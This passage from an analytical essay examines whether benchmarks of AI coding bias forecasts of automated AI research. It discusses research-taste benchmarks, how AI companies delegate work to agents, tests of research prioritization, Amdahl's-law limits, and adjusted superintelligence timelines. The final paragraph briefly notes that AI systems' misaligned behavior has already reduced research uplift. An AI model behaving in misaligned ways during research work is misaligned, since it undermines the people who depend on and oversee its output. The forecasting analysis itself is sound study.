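The count of 194 could change a lot with stricter or more lenient auditors. The comparison between the experiment a model ranked first and the one it wrote first is less sensitive to strictness, because the same auditors judged both. But the auditors tended to prefer obvious follow-ups and experiments that came out as predicted. Since models wrote obvious experiments first, this preference could have hidden a real benefit from ranking. Researchers who valued surprising questions more might have reached a different result.

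### What each test leaves to the model

| | TasteVal | METR's NanoGPT runs | rTaste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the problem | Jaffe and Sherburn | The contest's organizers | The model, starting from a given paper |
| Who designs the experiments | The model | The model | The model |
| Who writes the code | A fixed coding agent | The model | A separate AI agent |
| Can the model learn from one result before trying again? | Yes | Yes | No |
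| Does the model decide how to spend a limited budget? | Yes | Yes | No, every experiment runs |
| What counts as success | A score on hidden test data | Shorter training time | The judgment of AI models |
| Human comparison | Best of at least two experts | Estimated cost of past contributions | None |

Feedback probably explains much of the difference between the results. A model in TasteVal can start with a mediocre idea, see its score and try something better, so it can succeed without much foresight. In rTaste, as in the TASTE benchmark by Baig and colleagues, it has to judge proposals before seeing any results. Its first choices in rTaste were hard to distinguish from the experiments it had written first.

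TasteVal provides good evidence that leading models can match or beat experts at improving a solution when results arrive within hours. It provides weaker evidence about decisions researchers must make before a long, expensive training run. Jaffe and Sherburn warn that their forecasts would be too fast if problem selection, which TasteVal leaves out, improves more slowly.

rTaste comes closer to testing problem selection, but the papers still supplied the topic, and the models knew that every experiment would be run no matter which one they ranked first. Kanke proposes giving an agent a fixed budget to divide among its own experiments, letting it change its plans after the first results, and giving human researchers the same budget for comparison.

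## Evidence on setting priorities and leading research

Every experiment in rTaste ran, so ranking one idea above another involved no tradeoff, whereas a company that gives chips to one project has fewer for the others. Decisions about priorities are probably the hardest part of research to test, because a company makes few of them, the results take months, nobody carries out the rejected plan, and much of the information behind the choice is secret.

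### One quarter's computing power

Suppose a research lead has 600 chips for the next quarter and three projects that could use them: sparse attention, cleaner training data and a new post-training recipe. The lead hands them out in blocks of 200. The table gives invented figures for how many points each project would add to the next model's score on the company's internal tests. The lead can't see these figures.

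| Project | With 200 chips | With 400 chips | With 600 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| Cleaner data | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| New post-training recipe | 2 | 3 | 4 |

There are ten ways to hand out the three blocks. If the gains add up, the best plan gives sparse attention 400 chips and cleaner data 200, for a total of 12 points. An even split brings only 5, because sparse attention needs a larger run before it shows any benefit. A lead who split the chips evenly would not learn the other nine totals. They would see no gain from sparse attention and might conclude that the idea was bad, when the project only needed more chips.

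Luck makes the decision harder still to judge. If sparse attention has only an even chance of working at all, the best plan brings either 12 points or 3, an average of 7.5. The best plan without sparse attention (400 chips for data and 200 for post-training) always brings 7. The riskier plan is better by half a point on average, yet it does worse half the time. The difference between the two plans is either +5 or −4, which gives a standard deviation of 4.5. Even if the company could run both plans side by side every quarter, the number of quarters needed before the average advantage reached two standard errors would be:

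quarters = (2 × 4.5 / 0.5)² = 324

That is 81 years. With an advantage four times as large and the same amount of luck, it would still take about five years.

The value of a decision also depends on what other teams would have done with the chips. For example, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a description of AI use inside the company, reports that new security rules in August required staff to run the company's Astra model in more secure research environments. Over the following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, making up for about 85% of the drop. A test that recorded only the winning project's results would miss this kind of substitution.

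A fair test would need a record, started before the decision, of every plan under consideration, the chips and staff each would get, and the internal results available at the time. The lead and the model would each divide the budget without seeing the other's answer. They would also estimate every project's chance of success at several levels of funding, and agree on how and when to measure the results. The company would have to log changes of plan during the quarter, because a lead who takes chips from a failing project in week three has made a second decision.

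When the lead and the model disagreed, the company could flip a coin to choose between their plans. Over many decisions, this would compare the lead and the model fairly without requiring the company to run both plans, though few companies would leave a large training run to chance. A small pilot of the rejected project would take fewer resources, but it could mislead in the same way as the even split.

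Outsiders can rarely get such a record. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It reviewed internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. A benchmark of research priorities would face the same obstacle, because a realistic question would have to include a company's unpublished results.

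Leadership is harder to isolate than budgeting because it works through other people. A team can't repeat a project under a new leader without already knowing the answers, and a different team would have different abilities. Teams of AI agents don't have this problem. In rTaste, two copies of a model drafted experiments, a third criticized them, and a fourth chose and merged the final five. Kanke found that these teams didn't clearly propose better experiments than a single copy, though they cost about $24 per set of proposals instead of $15. But copies of a model don't compete for credit or threaten to resign, so this tests only one part of leadership, dividing work and combining the results.

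### What staff hand over and what they keep

OpenAI sorted its researchers' use of coding agents into Epoch AI's six categories of research work and counted the tokens in each. Use grew in every category between January and August 2026. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January, and technical help and run monitoring have grown notably since. High-level planning is still a minimal share of what the agents write. OpenAI says that people set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

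The company's description of who decides is better evidence than the token count. If an agent writes 500,000 tokens of code for sparse attention and another 500 advising the team to drop the project, planning makes up 0.1% of its output, although the advice may matter more than the code. A token count also doesn't show whether the lead followed the agent's advice or ignored it.

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday, counting a workday as eight hours. Colleagues report that agents are especially good at troubleshooting research infrastructure. Fewer researchers now post in one of the main technical help channels, and one team has stopped holding its help sessions.

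OpenAI also used an AI classifier to estimate how long a person would need for each task researchers gave to agents, and whether the agent succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. People still stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The analysis left out sessions with an uncertain outcome, which probably biases it toward routine work, as happens with benchmarks. A discussion of which project to drop is more likely to be left out than the repair of a crashed training run, because its outcome is usually unclear.

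Anthropic measures AI's role in its research by rating tasks rather than counting tokens. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and where computing power goes. The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the method for the first measurement in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its work records, chat messages and other documents from July 2026 and organized them into a tree of 542 nodes, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of work, and a separate Claude model rated AI's role on Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5.

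By August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was rated at or above the level where AI collaborates, and none was rated fully autonomous. Claude both gathered the evidence and gave the ratings, so the same bias could affect every figure. The sample also came from written records, so it may underrepresent decisions that people make in conversation.

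Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, describes the risk as a shift to AI making more consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take. But an AI can "lead" work on Epoch AI's scale without making such decisions. It reaches level 4 if it completes most of a task from a general request, under supervision. Someone who asks Claude for faster attention code, for example, has already chosen the direction. The share of work that Claude leads could therefore rise a long way while people still made every decision about priorities.

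The third measurement, how a company uses its computing power, is closer to prioritization because it shows the company's priorities in practice. IT之家 reports that Anthropic recorded this use for one week in July. Such figures can show that priorities changed, but not who decided to change them or whether another split would have worked better. Anthropic also cautions that safety research usually needs less computing power than training frontier models, so the share of computing power spent on safety doesn't measure the whole effort.

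Evidence from hiring is less direct. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that junior technical positions have made up a smaller share of the company's hiring. Hiring managers increasingly emphasize autonomy and judgment over technical knowledge and implementation. By August, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked, and human attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. These changes are consistent with agents having taken over more implementation than judgment, although a company may also change its hiring based on what it expects AI to do next.

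Kanke reports that METR saw no sign of agents deciding the research agenda or the budget when it reviewed four laboratories from outside in early 2026. Asking staff how much they delegate would be simpler but would provide weak evidence. METR (2026) criticized Anthropic's use of a staff survey in an earlier risk report, citing the sample size, the coarse questions, the framing, and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

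Research can speed up considerably while people still set its priorities and lead it. METR later estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. Lorica reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times for this estimate, depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. According to Globaia's summary, the gain comes mainly from AI helping researchers. AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though researchers described "signs of life".

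### The intern and the researcher

OpenAI names its goals for automated research after jobs. The first was to build an automated research intern by September 2026. OpenAI defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached this goal. The second goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This system would work under human supervision to advance both deep learning and alignment, the effort to make AI follow human intentions and values.

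These titles indicate how much a system decides for itself more than how skilled it is, since work that takes a skilled researcher several days could be too difficult for many human interns. An automated intern could build and test sparse attention after someone had chosen the project, while an automated researcher would presumably have to find promising projects and decide what to do with the results.

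By this definition, OpenAI's frequent interventions are consistent with its claim to have an automated intern, because human direction is part of an intern's job. A system that spends a month carrying out someone else's specification is still doing an intern's job rather than a researcher's. Even the second milestone includes human supervision, so OpenAI could reach it while people still decided how to divide the company's computing budget.

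Wang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Act As a Real Researcher*, plan a series of benchmarks, abbreviated AARR, with a similar progression from intern to assistant to scientist. The first, the intern benchmark, has 82 tasks. Its makers, who ranged from undergraduate interns to senior doctoral students, wrote tasks that people find easy but agents often get wrong. In one, the agent reviews a paper whose experimental results all have identical last digits, a strong sign of fabrication. Only one of the 16 combinations of model and agent software detected this.

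Some tasks come close to research judgment, such as recognizing a dead end or disagreeing with a person's instructions. The scores imply that the category for independent thinking has 13 tasks, and the best combination overall, which used Claude Opus 4.7, solved ten of them. By comparison, it solved eight of the 14 practical tasks and 68.3% of the whole benchmark. So judgment wasn't its weakest area, but these categories have few tasks and almost every run took less than ten minutes.

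A script grades each answer, often by matching it against expected patterns. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the grading less robust. They plan to use AI judges for some open-ended questions in the assistant stage and to recruit volunteers to write more tasks. The scientist stage would test independent research with minimal supervision, so a model could pass it without showing that it can lead other people.

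### Proposed tests of larger decisions

The table compares AARR with five other approaches. The costs are rough expectations, since some of these tests don't yet exist for research priorities.

| Approach | What the model or classifier receives | How grading works | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reusing finished work | A vague request based on an engineer's completed project | AI judges, checked against people | Engineers' time |
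| Separating judgment from implementation | Evidence that others have gathered | Expert opinion or later results | Collecting the evidence |
| AARR | Research materials and tools | Scripts, later also AI judges | Writing tasks by hand |
| Simulated organizations | A budget and staff inside a program | Simulated profit or progress | Building a believable simulation |
| Classifying usage logs | Records of real work sessions | An AI classifier sorts the decisions | Access to private records |
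| Logging decisions in advance | The information the lead has | Later results | Months of waiting |

*Benchmarking Real Work*, a proposal from May 2026, would turn an engineer's finished work into deliberately vague tasks. For example, the AI might be told that training is too slow, with no mention of attention or a target speed. The finished project shows that at least one good answer exists and gives the AI judges an answer to compare others with. People would have to check a sample of the judges' decisions. At the $119 an hour that TasteVal's developers used for their experts, 100 tasks would cost about $48,000 if each took four hours to prepare and check. The main weakness is that finished work comes from projects that someone chose to start and complete. Judges may also favor answers that resemble the engineer's.

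Yilin Huang's 2026 position paper argues for measuring judgment separately from implementation, as TasteVal does for experiments. Applied to priorities, this could mean giving a model the pilot results for three projects and asking it only to divide the 600 chips. Each answer would take little compute because no agent has to write code, but the grader would still need to know what other allocations would have achieved. Separating judgment from implementation can also remove information that matters. An engineer who spends a week debugging sparse attention may learn that it will never run efficiently on the company's chips, and a short summary might leave that out.

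A simulated organization makes up for the shortage of decisions. A program could hold a hidden table of gains like the one above, let a model run a research budget, and replay the same quarter with every possible split of the budget. Simulating the 324 quarters needed to detect a half-point advantage might then take an afternoon. A simulated business has the same benefits, with profit as the score. But the designer decides how projects respond to money and staff, so a high score may show only that the model has inferred the designer's assumptions. Language models playing the employees may also be easier to persuade than real colleagues.

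Usage logs show what people delegate in real work, but not whether the decisions were good. Anthropic used a model to classify sessions of its Claude Code software by type of work, then checked the results against automatically recorded data. Writing, fixing and testing code made up about 56% of sessions, and planning or exploring made up 14%. Planning here includes working out a change to a program before making it, which is very different from choosing a company's next project. To be useful for forecasting, a log would have to record separately whether an agent compared several projects, recommended one, or made the final choice, and whether a person overruled it.

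Past research decisions can also be used to test models. Anthropic's June 2026 report *When AI builds itself* compares models' suggestions for the next step in a research project with the step a person took. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gives the models' success rate as 51% in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But Tom's Hardware points out that Anthropic deliberately picked 129 moments at which the human's choice left room for improvement.

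That selection favors the model. Suppose a person and a model each choose a good step 70% of the time, independently of each other. If the test includes only moments when the person chose badly, the model will do better in 70% of them, even though they are equally able. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure alone, if Anthropic used the same moments both times. With 129 moments, the margin of error on the later figure is about eight percentage points. The test also covers steps within a project, so it measures experimental taste more than prioritization.

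Logging decisions before anyone knows the outcome avoids this kind of selection. Kanke did so on a small scale with the models' forecasts in rTaste. A company could do the same with its research leads and score both sides with the Brier score, a standard penalty for forecasts:

penalty = (p − outcome)²

The penalty for each forecast is (p − outcome)², where p is the forecast probability and the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If a lead gives a sparse attention project a 50% chance of success and a model gives it 80%, the lead's penalty is 0.25 either way, while the model's is 0.04 if the project works and 0.64 if it fails. The one with the lower average penalty over many forecasts is the better forecaster. Since each decision can include forecasts for several projects, evidence accumulates faster than it would from the quarterly totals alone.

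The penalty still can't apply to projects that nobody funds, so a model could be badly wrong about those without being penalized. The company could set aside 5% of its chips for rejected projects picked at random, but in the example that would be 30 chips, far too few to find out whether sparse attention works.

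## Whether the bias makes forecasts too early or too late

Nobody has published results showing how quickly AI is improving at problem selection, prioritization or leadership. Forecasters can still assume a size for the gap between AI's coding ability and its judgment, and a speed at which its judgment improves, then estimate how much the gap would change their predicted dates.

### How far a gap moves the date

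Suppose time horizons on judgment-heavy tasks are k times shorter than on well-specified ones, and both double every d months. Judgment then reaches any given horizon log2(k) doublings after coding does, so the date slips by:

slip = d × log2(k)

If time horizons double every 4 months and are 8 times shorter for judgment than for routine work, judgment is three doublings, or one year, behind. The delay is the same whether the goal is near or distant.

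If the judgment horizon doubles more slowly, every j months, the slip also depends on N, the number of doublings that coding still needs to reach the goal:

slip = (j − d) × N + j × log2(k)

The table assumes a coding horizon that starts at 12 hours and doubles every 4 months, and a judgment horizon that starts one-eighth as long.

| Horizon required | Doublings left for coding | Slip if judgment doubles every 4 months | Every 6 months | Every 12 months |
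|---|---|---|---|---|
| A working month | 3.8 | 12 months | 26 months | 66 months |
| A working year | 7.4 | 12 months | 33 months | 95 months |
| 100 working years | 14.0 | 12 months | 46 months | 148 months |

Even a very large gap has a limited effect if it stays constant. If judgment horizons were a thousand times shorter but doubled just as quickly, the delay would be 40 months. A slower rate of improvement can delay even the nearest goal in the table by more than that.

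The measured gaps imply delays of a few months to about three years. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about six times shorter when based on project maintainers' decisions than when based on automatic tests, which implies a delay of 11 months if horizons double every 4 months. Horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, which implies a delay of 21 to 27 months at that rate, or up to 3.3 years at the slower rate at the time. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score in TasteVal, two models' compute multipliers fell to 49% and 40% of their usual values, a loss of three to four months of progress at the benchmark's recent pace.

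None of these comparisons established that performance improves more slowly in the harder condition, but most were too small to rule it out. They also cover code quality, screen navigation and experiments without a visible score, so they provide little information about how fast AI is getting better at choosing problems.

In this simple model, the bias can make a forecast too early but never too late. Full automation requires automating both coding and judgment, so its date is whichever of those two dates is later. If judgment were automated first, a forecast based on coding would still be right. A forecast can be too late only for reasons outside the model. The forecaster may have added more time for judgment than it needs, or better judgment may speed up research enough to make every date earlier, including the one for coding.

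### Speeding up part of the work

Missing abilities also limit how much AI can accelerate research along the way. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the overall speedup when a share a of the work goes s times faster and the rest stays the same:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − a) + a / s)

Suppose the sparse-attention project takes 100 working days, of which 80 go to writing code, debugging and watching runs, and 20 to choosing the problem, designing experiments and interpreting results. If AI does the first part ten times faster, the project takes 8 + 20 = 28 days, a speedup of about 3.6. If AI does that part a hundred times faster, the project still takes almost 21 days.

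| Share of the work sped up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, an essay from April 2025, applies this rule to the *AI 2027* scenario. The scenario's forecasters expected AI to make research 5 times faster with a superhuman coder, 25 times faster with a superhuman AI researcher and 250 times faster with a superintelligent one. For research to become 25 times faster, at most 4% of the work can stay at its old pace, and for it to become 250 times faster, at most 0.4% can.

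The forecasters' median estimate was that people working without AI would take 3.4 years to get from the superhuman coder to the superhuman AI researcher. A speedup of between 5 and 25 cuts that to between two and eight months. If a fifth of the work stayed at human speed, the speedup couldn't exceed 5 and the step would take at least eight months. The next step, to the superintelligent researcher, would take people 19 years. The scenario cuts this to between one and nine months, but it would take almost four years with the speedup capped at 5. A small amount of work that AI can't do therefore has little effect on the first date but a large effect on the later ones. The AI Futures Model no longer uses these multipliers, but the same arithmetic applies to any forecast that relies on very large speedups.

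*Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction* gives the example of a research process with 200 activities. AI is far better than people at most of them but no better at ten, which make up at least 1% of the work, so progress can be at most 100 times faster. One reply is that AI with human-level skill at those ten could still do them 30 times faster, which raises the limit to 3,000 times. *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"* concedes that the original essay misinterpreted the superhuman AI researcher, but says the highest speedups are still hard to accept.

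The reply is convincing for work that consists of thinking, but it doesn't apply to time spent waiting. A training run on a fixed number of chips takes just as long however quickly an AI can read the results.

### When many experiments can replace good ones

Amdahl's law accounts only for time, and researchers spend little dedicated time choosing what to do. If judgment takes up 5% of a project's time, automating everything else could still make the project up to 20 times faster. But a poor choice can waste the other 95%, so the quality of the choices matters as well as the time they take.

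Suppose one in five of a human team's ideas works, compared with one in 20 of the ideas AI agents come up with. The team can code ten experiments a week, so it finds two improvements. The agents can code a hundred, so they find five. They find more because they run ten times as many experiments, and their ideas are still a quarter as likely to work.

Now suppose each experiment needs a large training run and the company has enough chips for only ten runs a week. The team still finds two improvements a week, while the AI finds one every two weeks. The AI's faster coding no longer makes up for its poor choice of experiments, so the company would do better to have people choose the experiments and AI write the code.

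Running many weak experiments also requires a reliable test of success. If the test wrongly passes 5% of failed ideas, the AI's 95 weekly failures produce almost five false successes, about as many as its real ones. The human team's eight weekly failures produce one false success every two and a half weeks.

Small experiments also don't always show what will work in a large model. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the algorithms for the first stage of training improve 1.5-fold a year at small scale but 2.5-fold at the scale of leading models. Some improvements therefore appear only in expensive runs. Cutting back on final training runs wouldn't free much computing for more of these experiments. By one estimate they cite, final runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, so diverting all of it to experiments would have increased experimental computing by 11%.

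Choosing better experiments can also make up for slow coding, which was *AI 2027*'s answer to the bottleneck argument. Suppose coding takes half of researchers' time and AI doesn't speed it up at all. Amdahl's law limits the speedup to 2, but if AI picked experiments that were each three times as valuable, progress would triple. The essay responds that choosing better experiments is an advanced skill, which AI will probably acquire well after it can run them.

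TasteVal is evidence against that order, at least for short experiments. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half the chip time that the best experts needed. Kokotajlo's latest forecast at that point still put the Automated Coder more than a year and a half away.

### Reasons to expect later dates

The essay on Amdahl's law points out that besides designing and running experiments, AI researchers collect and clean data, build evaluations, manage training runs and check for safety problems. Improving a model's legal analysis or business planning may also require experts in those fields to judge its work. Because the work is so varied, some of it will probably be much harder to automate than the rest.

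Lifland replied that *AI 2027*'s forecast was meant to cover everything a company's researchers and engineers do to make AI better at AI research, although he wasn't sure it had been right to treat data generation separately. He also expected research taste to carry over fairly well between fields. Epoch AI's point that AI may not need to do every human task, such as writing memos, shortens the list further. These replies are reasonable, but they rest on intuition about how the abilities fit together, and Lifland called for more research.

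A second reason for later dates is that judgment is hard to train. A model can make thousands of attempts at a coding task in a day, but a company makes few decisions about large training runs in a year and may wait months to learn how each turned out.

The best reply is that Wen and colleagues trained a model to predict which of two methods works better. Jaffe and Sherburn add that AI companies may not yet be training directly for experimental taste, in which case the recent gains are a by-product of general progress and direct training could produce more. But this reply applies only where the results of many similar choices have been recorded, and companies have no such record for prioritization.

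Progress could also slow as the easy gains run out, but the NanoGPT contest suggests that modest improvements can add up to a large gain before then.

The essay cites Hofstadter's law, the joke that everything takes longer than expected, even after allowing for Hofstadter's law. Lifland accepted this as a reasonable criticism of forecasts that resemble project plans. Kokotajlo thinks AI has spent ten years overcoming one supposed limitation after another. Another reader pointed out that the essay's objections, applied in 2020, would have ruled out much of what AI could do by 2025.

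The record so far supports a moderate correction toward later dates. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* estimates that AI has progressed 70% to 90% as fast as *AI 2027* predicted. At 75% of the expected pace, a wait of two years becomes two years and eight months. That comparison uses the scenario's early stages, when most of the predicted progress was in coding, so it is weak evidence about whether poor judgment would slow progress later.

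### Reasons to expect earlier dates

Forecasters may have underestimated how quickly AI's taste improves. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project's introduction to its current model, explains that most of the model's parameters are intuitive guesses. The people who built the model disagree considerably about the rate at which taste improves, one of its most important parameters. After the P-Zero results, Lifland raised his estimate from 2.1 to 2.3, while Brendan Halstead, another of the project's forecasters, chose 2.69 and Kokotajlo kept his earlier estimate of 3.

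The objection to raising it much further is that TasteVal's performance multiplier has grown far more slowly than its compute multiplier. If the goal is to get better results than people can, growth in the performance multiplier may matter more than savings in chip time.

Tests may also understate what models can already do, because the software and instructions used with them are imperfect. But when Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking during its experiments, which raised the cost by 53%, the estimated gain equaled only 1.4 months of progress at the recent rate. If a company spent far more on Opus 5.5 than they did, and that doubled the model's compute multiplier, the forecast date would move by only three months. Better use of current models matters more for estimating what AI can do this year than for forecasting the 2030s.

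Jaffe and Sherburn also think AI's advantage is probably growing faster when many experiments run at once, as they do at AI companies. If so, their trend is too slow, but nobody has measured this.

AI may not need to work the way people do, either. Once a company has a vast amount of AI labor, it could shift to research that needs more thinking and less computing power. Partly for this reason, in December 2025 Lifland put the probability of getting from an Automated Coder to superintelligence within three years at 60%, up from the model's 43%. His other main reason was that AI would automate chip design, chip production and much of the economy. How far research can shift this way depends on how many important improvements show up only in large runs.

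### Putting a measured rate into the AI Futures Model

Jaffe and Sherburn replaced the guessed value in the model with their own measurement to see how much the model's dates would change. The result depends largely on whether the model produces a taste-only singularity, a feedback loop in which better taste makes each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed take less time than the last, without any extra coding or computing power.

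Better software improves AI's research taste, which makes every experiment more productive, but it also makes further improvements harder to find. Suppose that each doubling of software efficiency requires 1.5 times as much research effort as the last. If the better taste from one doubling makes the same experiments 1.3 times as productive, the next doubling takes 1.5/1.3, or about 1.15 times as long, and progress slows. If it makes them 1.7 times as productive, the next doubling takes about 0.88 times as long, and progress accelerates.

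The AI Futures Model expresses improvements in taste per unit of general ability, so Jaffe and Sherburn compared the compute multiplier with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Since December 2025, the multiplier has doubled every 4.6 ECI points, while Kokotajlo's parameters from August 2026 imply a doubling about every 8 points. The table shows the change over 10,000 simulations.

| | Kokotajlo's parameters | With TasteVal's rate |
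|---|---|---|
| ECI points per doubling of taste | About 8 | 4.6 |
| Chance of a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median arrival of superintelligence | 2030.5 | 2028.9 |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

The median moves 1.6 years earlier, from mid-2030 to late 2028. Lifland assumes slower improvement in taste, so the same substitution would probably change his forecast more.

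Jaffe and Sherburn call these results naive extrapolations, not forecasts. The 95% interval for their rate is 3.1 to 8.8 points per doubling, which includes Kokotajlo's 8. Before December 2025, a doubling took 15.7 points, about half the speed he assumed. Their measurement suggests that his value of 8 may be too cautious but doesn't rule it out.

They also assume that the rate since December 2025 will continue and that it applies to research inside AI companies as well as to small experiments with quick results. At the current pace of about 15 ECI points a year, two more years would bring 6.5 doublings and make AI's experimental taste about 90 times better. No benchmark has tested whether experiments can reveal that much more per hour of chip time.

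The most doubtful assumption is that the parts of taste TasteVal leaves out, including problem selection, improve as fast as the part it measures. Suppose, for illustration, that overall taste is the geometric mean of experimental taste and problem selection. If experimental taste doubles every 4.6 ECI points and problem selection every 15.7, overall taste doubles every 7.1 points. That is close to Kokotajlo's existing estimate, so most of the effect on the date would disappear. If problem selection didn't improve at all, overall taste would double every 9.2 points, which is slower than he assumes.

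The limited evidence gives some reason to expect a lag. Claude Opus 5 scored slightly above the best experts on TasteVal, with a compute multiplier of 1.29, but did about as well as guessing on TASTE, the benchmark of research proposals from Anthropic. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because TASTE measures agreement with experts, but an AI can evidently excel at one part of taste and do poorly on a test of another.

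### Putting it into the economic model

Cunningham and colleagues left taste out of their estimate that AI progress becomes self-sustaining if one more ECI point raises research productivity by about 15%. Jaffe and Sherburn add it as a second way for AI to help. If taste doubles every 4.6 points, each point makes experimental computing about 15% more productive (ln 2 / 4.6 = 0.151). Their result amounts to a simple condition:

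γ × K + 0.151 × E > 0.154

K is the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers, and E is the share that goes to experiments directed by AI. The return to researcher quality, γ, measures how much more useful each AI researcher becomes with one more ECI point. Cunningham and colleagues put γ between 0.15 and 0.3, a gain of 16% to 35% per point.

In a fully automated company, K and E add up to 1. If 60% of spending goes to experiments, γ has to be at least 0.16, near the bottom of the range. Jaffe and Sherburn find that a γ above about 0.21 is enough for almost any division of spending. But with the slowest rate in their interval, the company that spends 60% on experiments would need a γ of 0.27.

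The result depends on automating everything. If a third of spending still goes to human researchers and 30% to experiments, γ has to be almost 0.3, the top of the range. If experiments take a larger share, no value in the range is high enough. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing models, and experiments already use most research computing. A company that spends this way would probably fall short even if AI's taste improved as fast as TasteVal suggests.

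If algorithms are improving fast enough to lower the threshold to about 7%, a company that spent 60% of its research budget on AI-directed experiments would cross it through better taste alone, even if it spent the rest on people. Jaffe and Sherburn also assume that the original estimate of γ doesn't already include experimental taste. If it does, they have counted some of the benefit twice.

### Coding, experiment design and leadership

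The bias affects different milestones in different ways, so a single correction for all of AI research would be misleading.

Benchmarks are most informative about automated coding, since they consist largely of coding tasks. The main thing they leave out is whether the code is good enough to use, and the measured gap there amounts to about a year if time horizons double every 4 months. A forecast that extends time horizons with a low threshold is probably too early by roughly that much. But results on taste can also support an earlier date for automated coding. Halstead took the early P-Zero results as evidence for an earlier Automated Coder, reasoning that if AI is already close to experts in taste, human-level coding is probably nearer than he had thought.

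Forecasts of automated experiment design may well be too late. The best models already match or beat experts on problems with a clear score and results within hours. A forecast in which AI develops good experimental taste only after automating coding gets the order wrong for this kind of work. There is no comparable evidence for experiments that take months on thousands of chips.

Extending a benchmark trend is most likely to give too early a date when the forecast is for automated research leadership. The trend gives a date only if AI's ability to choose problems, set priorities and manage teams keeps up with its coding ability. In December 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecasts were 2030 for an Automated Coder and 2031 for a Superhuman AI Researcher, which must also match the best human at setting research directions. If AI's time horizons were 8 times shorter for judgment-heavy work than for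 coding and doubled every 4 months, the one-year gap between his dates would be about right. If they doubled every 6 months instead and the work required a horizon of a working year, the gap would be 33 months and his second date would be almost two years too early. AI with strong experimental taste could shorten that gap by speeding up research in the meantime.

### Corrections already in the forecasts

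Many forecasters know that benchmarks omit part of the work and adjust their dates to account for it. Whether a published forecast is too early or too late therefore depends on both the bias in the trend and the size of the adjustment.

Forecasters' adjustments to their models' dates have been unstable. By the end of 2025, Lifland thought his adjusted date of 2030 for *AI 2027*'s superhuman coder looked more accurate than the model's 2028. He then adjusted a new model's median for an Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, to allow for unknown problems with the model and possible shortages of training data. Kokotajlo added a year to the same model's date. Within months, the AI Futures Project reported that both had moved their forecasts earlier by about a year and a half. By August 2026, Kokotajlo's date was a month earlier than the model's.

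Halstead widened his range instead of moving every date by a fixed amount. The model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, and he lowered these to 60% and 80%. A wider range seems a better response to work that nobody has measured, because the missing abilities could arrive soon or take decades.

The right adjustment also depends on which trend a forecaster extends. A forecast based on time horizons has to allow for messy work, which coding uplift already reflects. A forecaster who starts from an uplift-based date of mid-2028 and adds a year because AI's code needs cleaning up counts the same delay twice. Halstead makes a similar point about AI's poor reasoning and misaligned behavior, which have already reduced uplift and so should already be in the trend. A further allowance would be needed only if reasoning and alignment improved more slowly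 than technical skill and began to hold it back.
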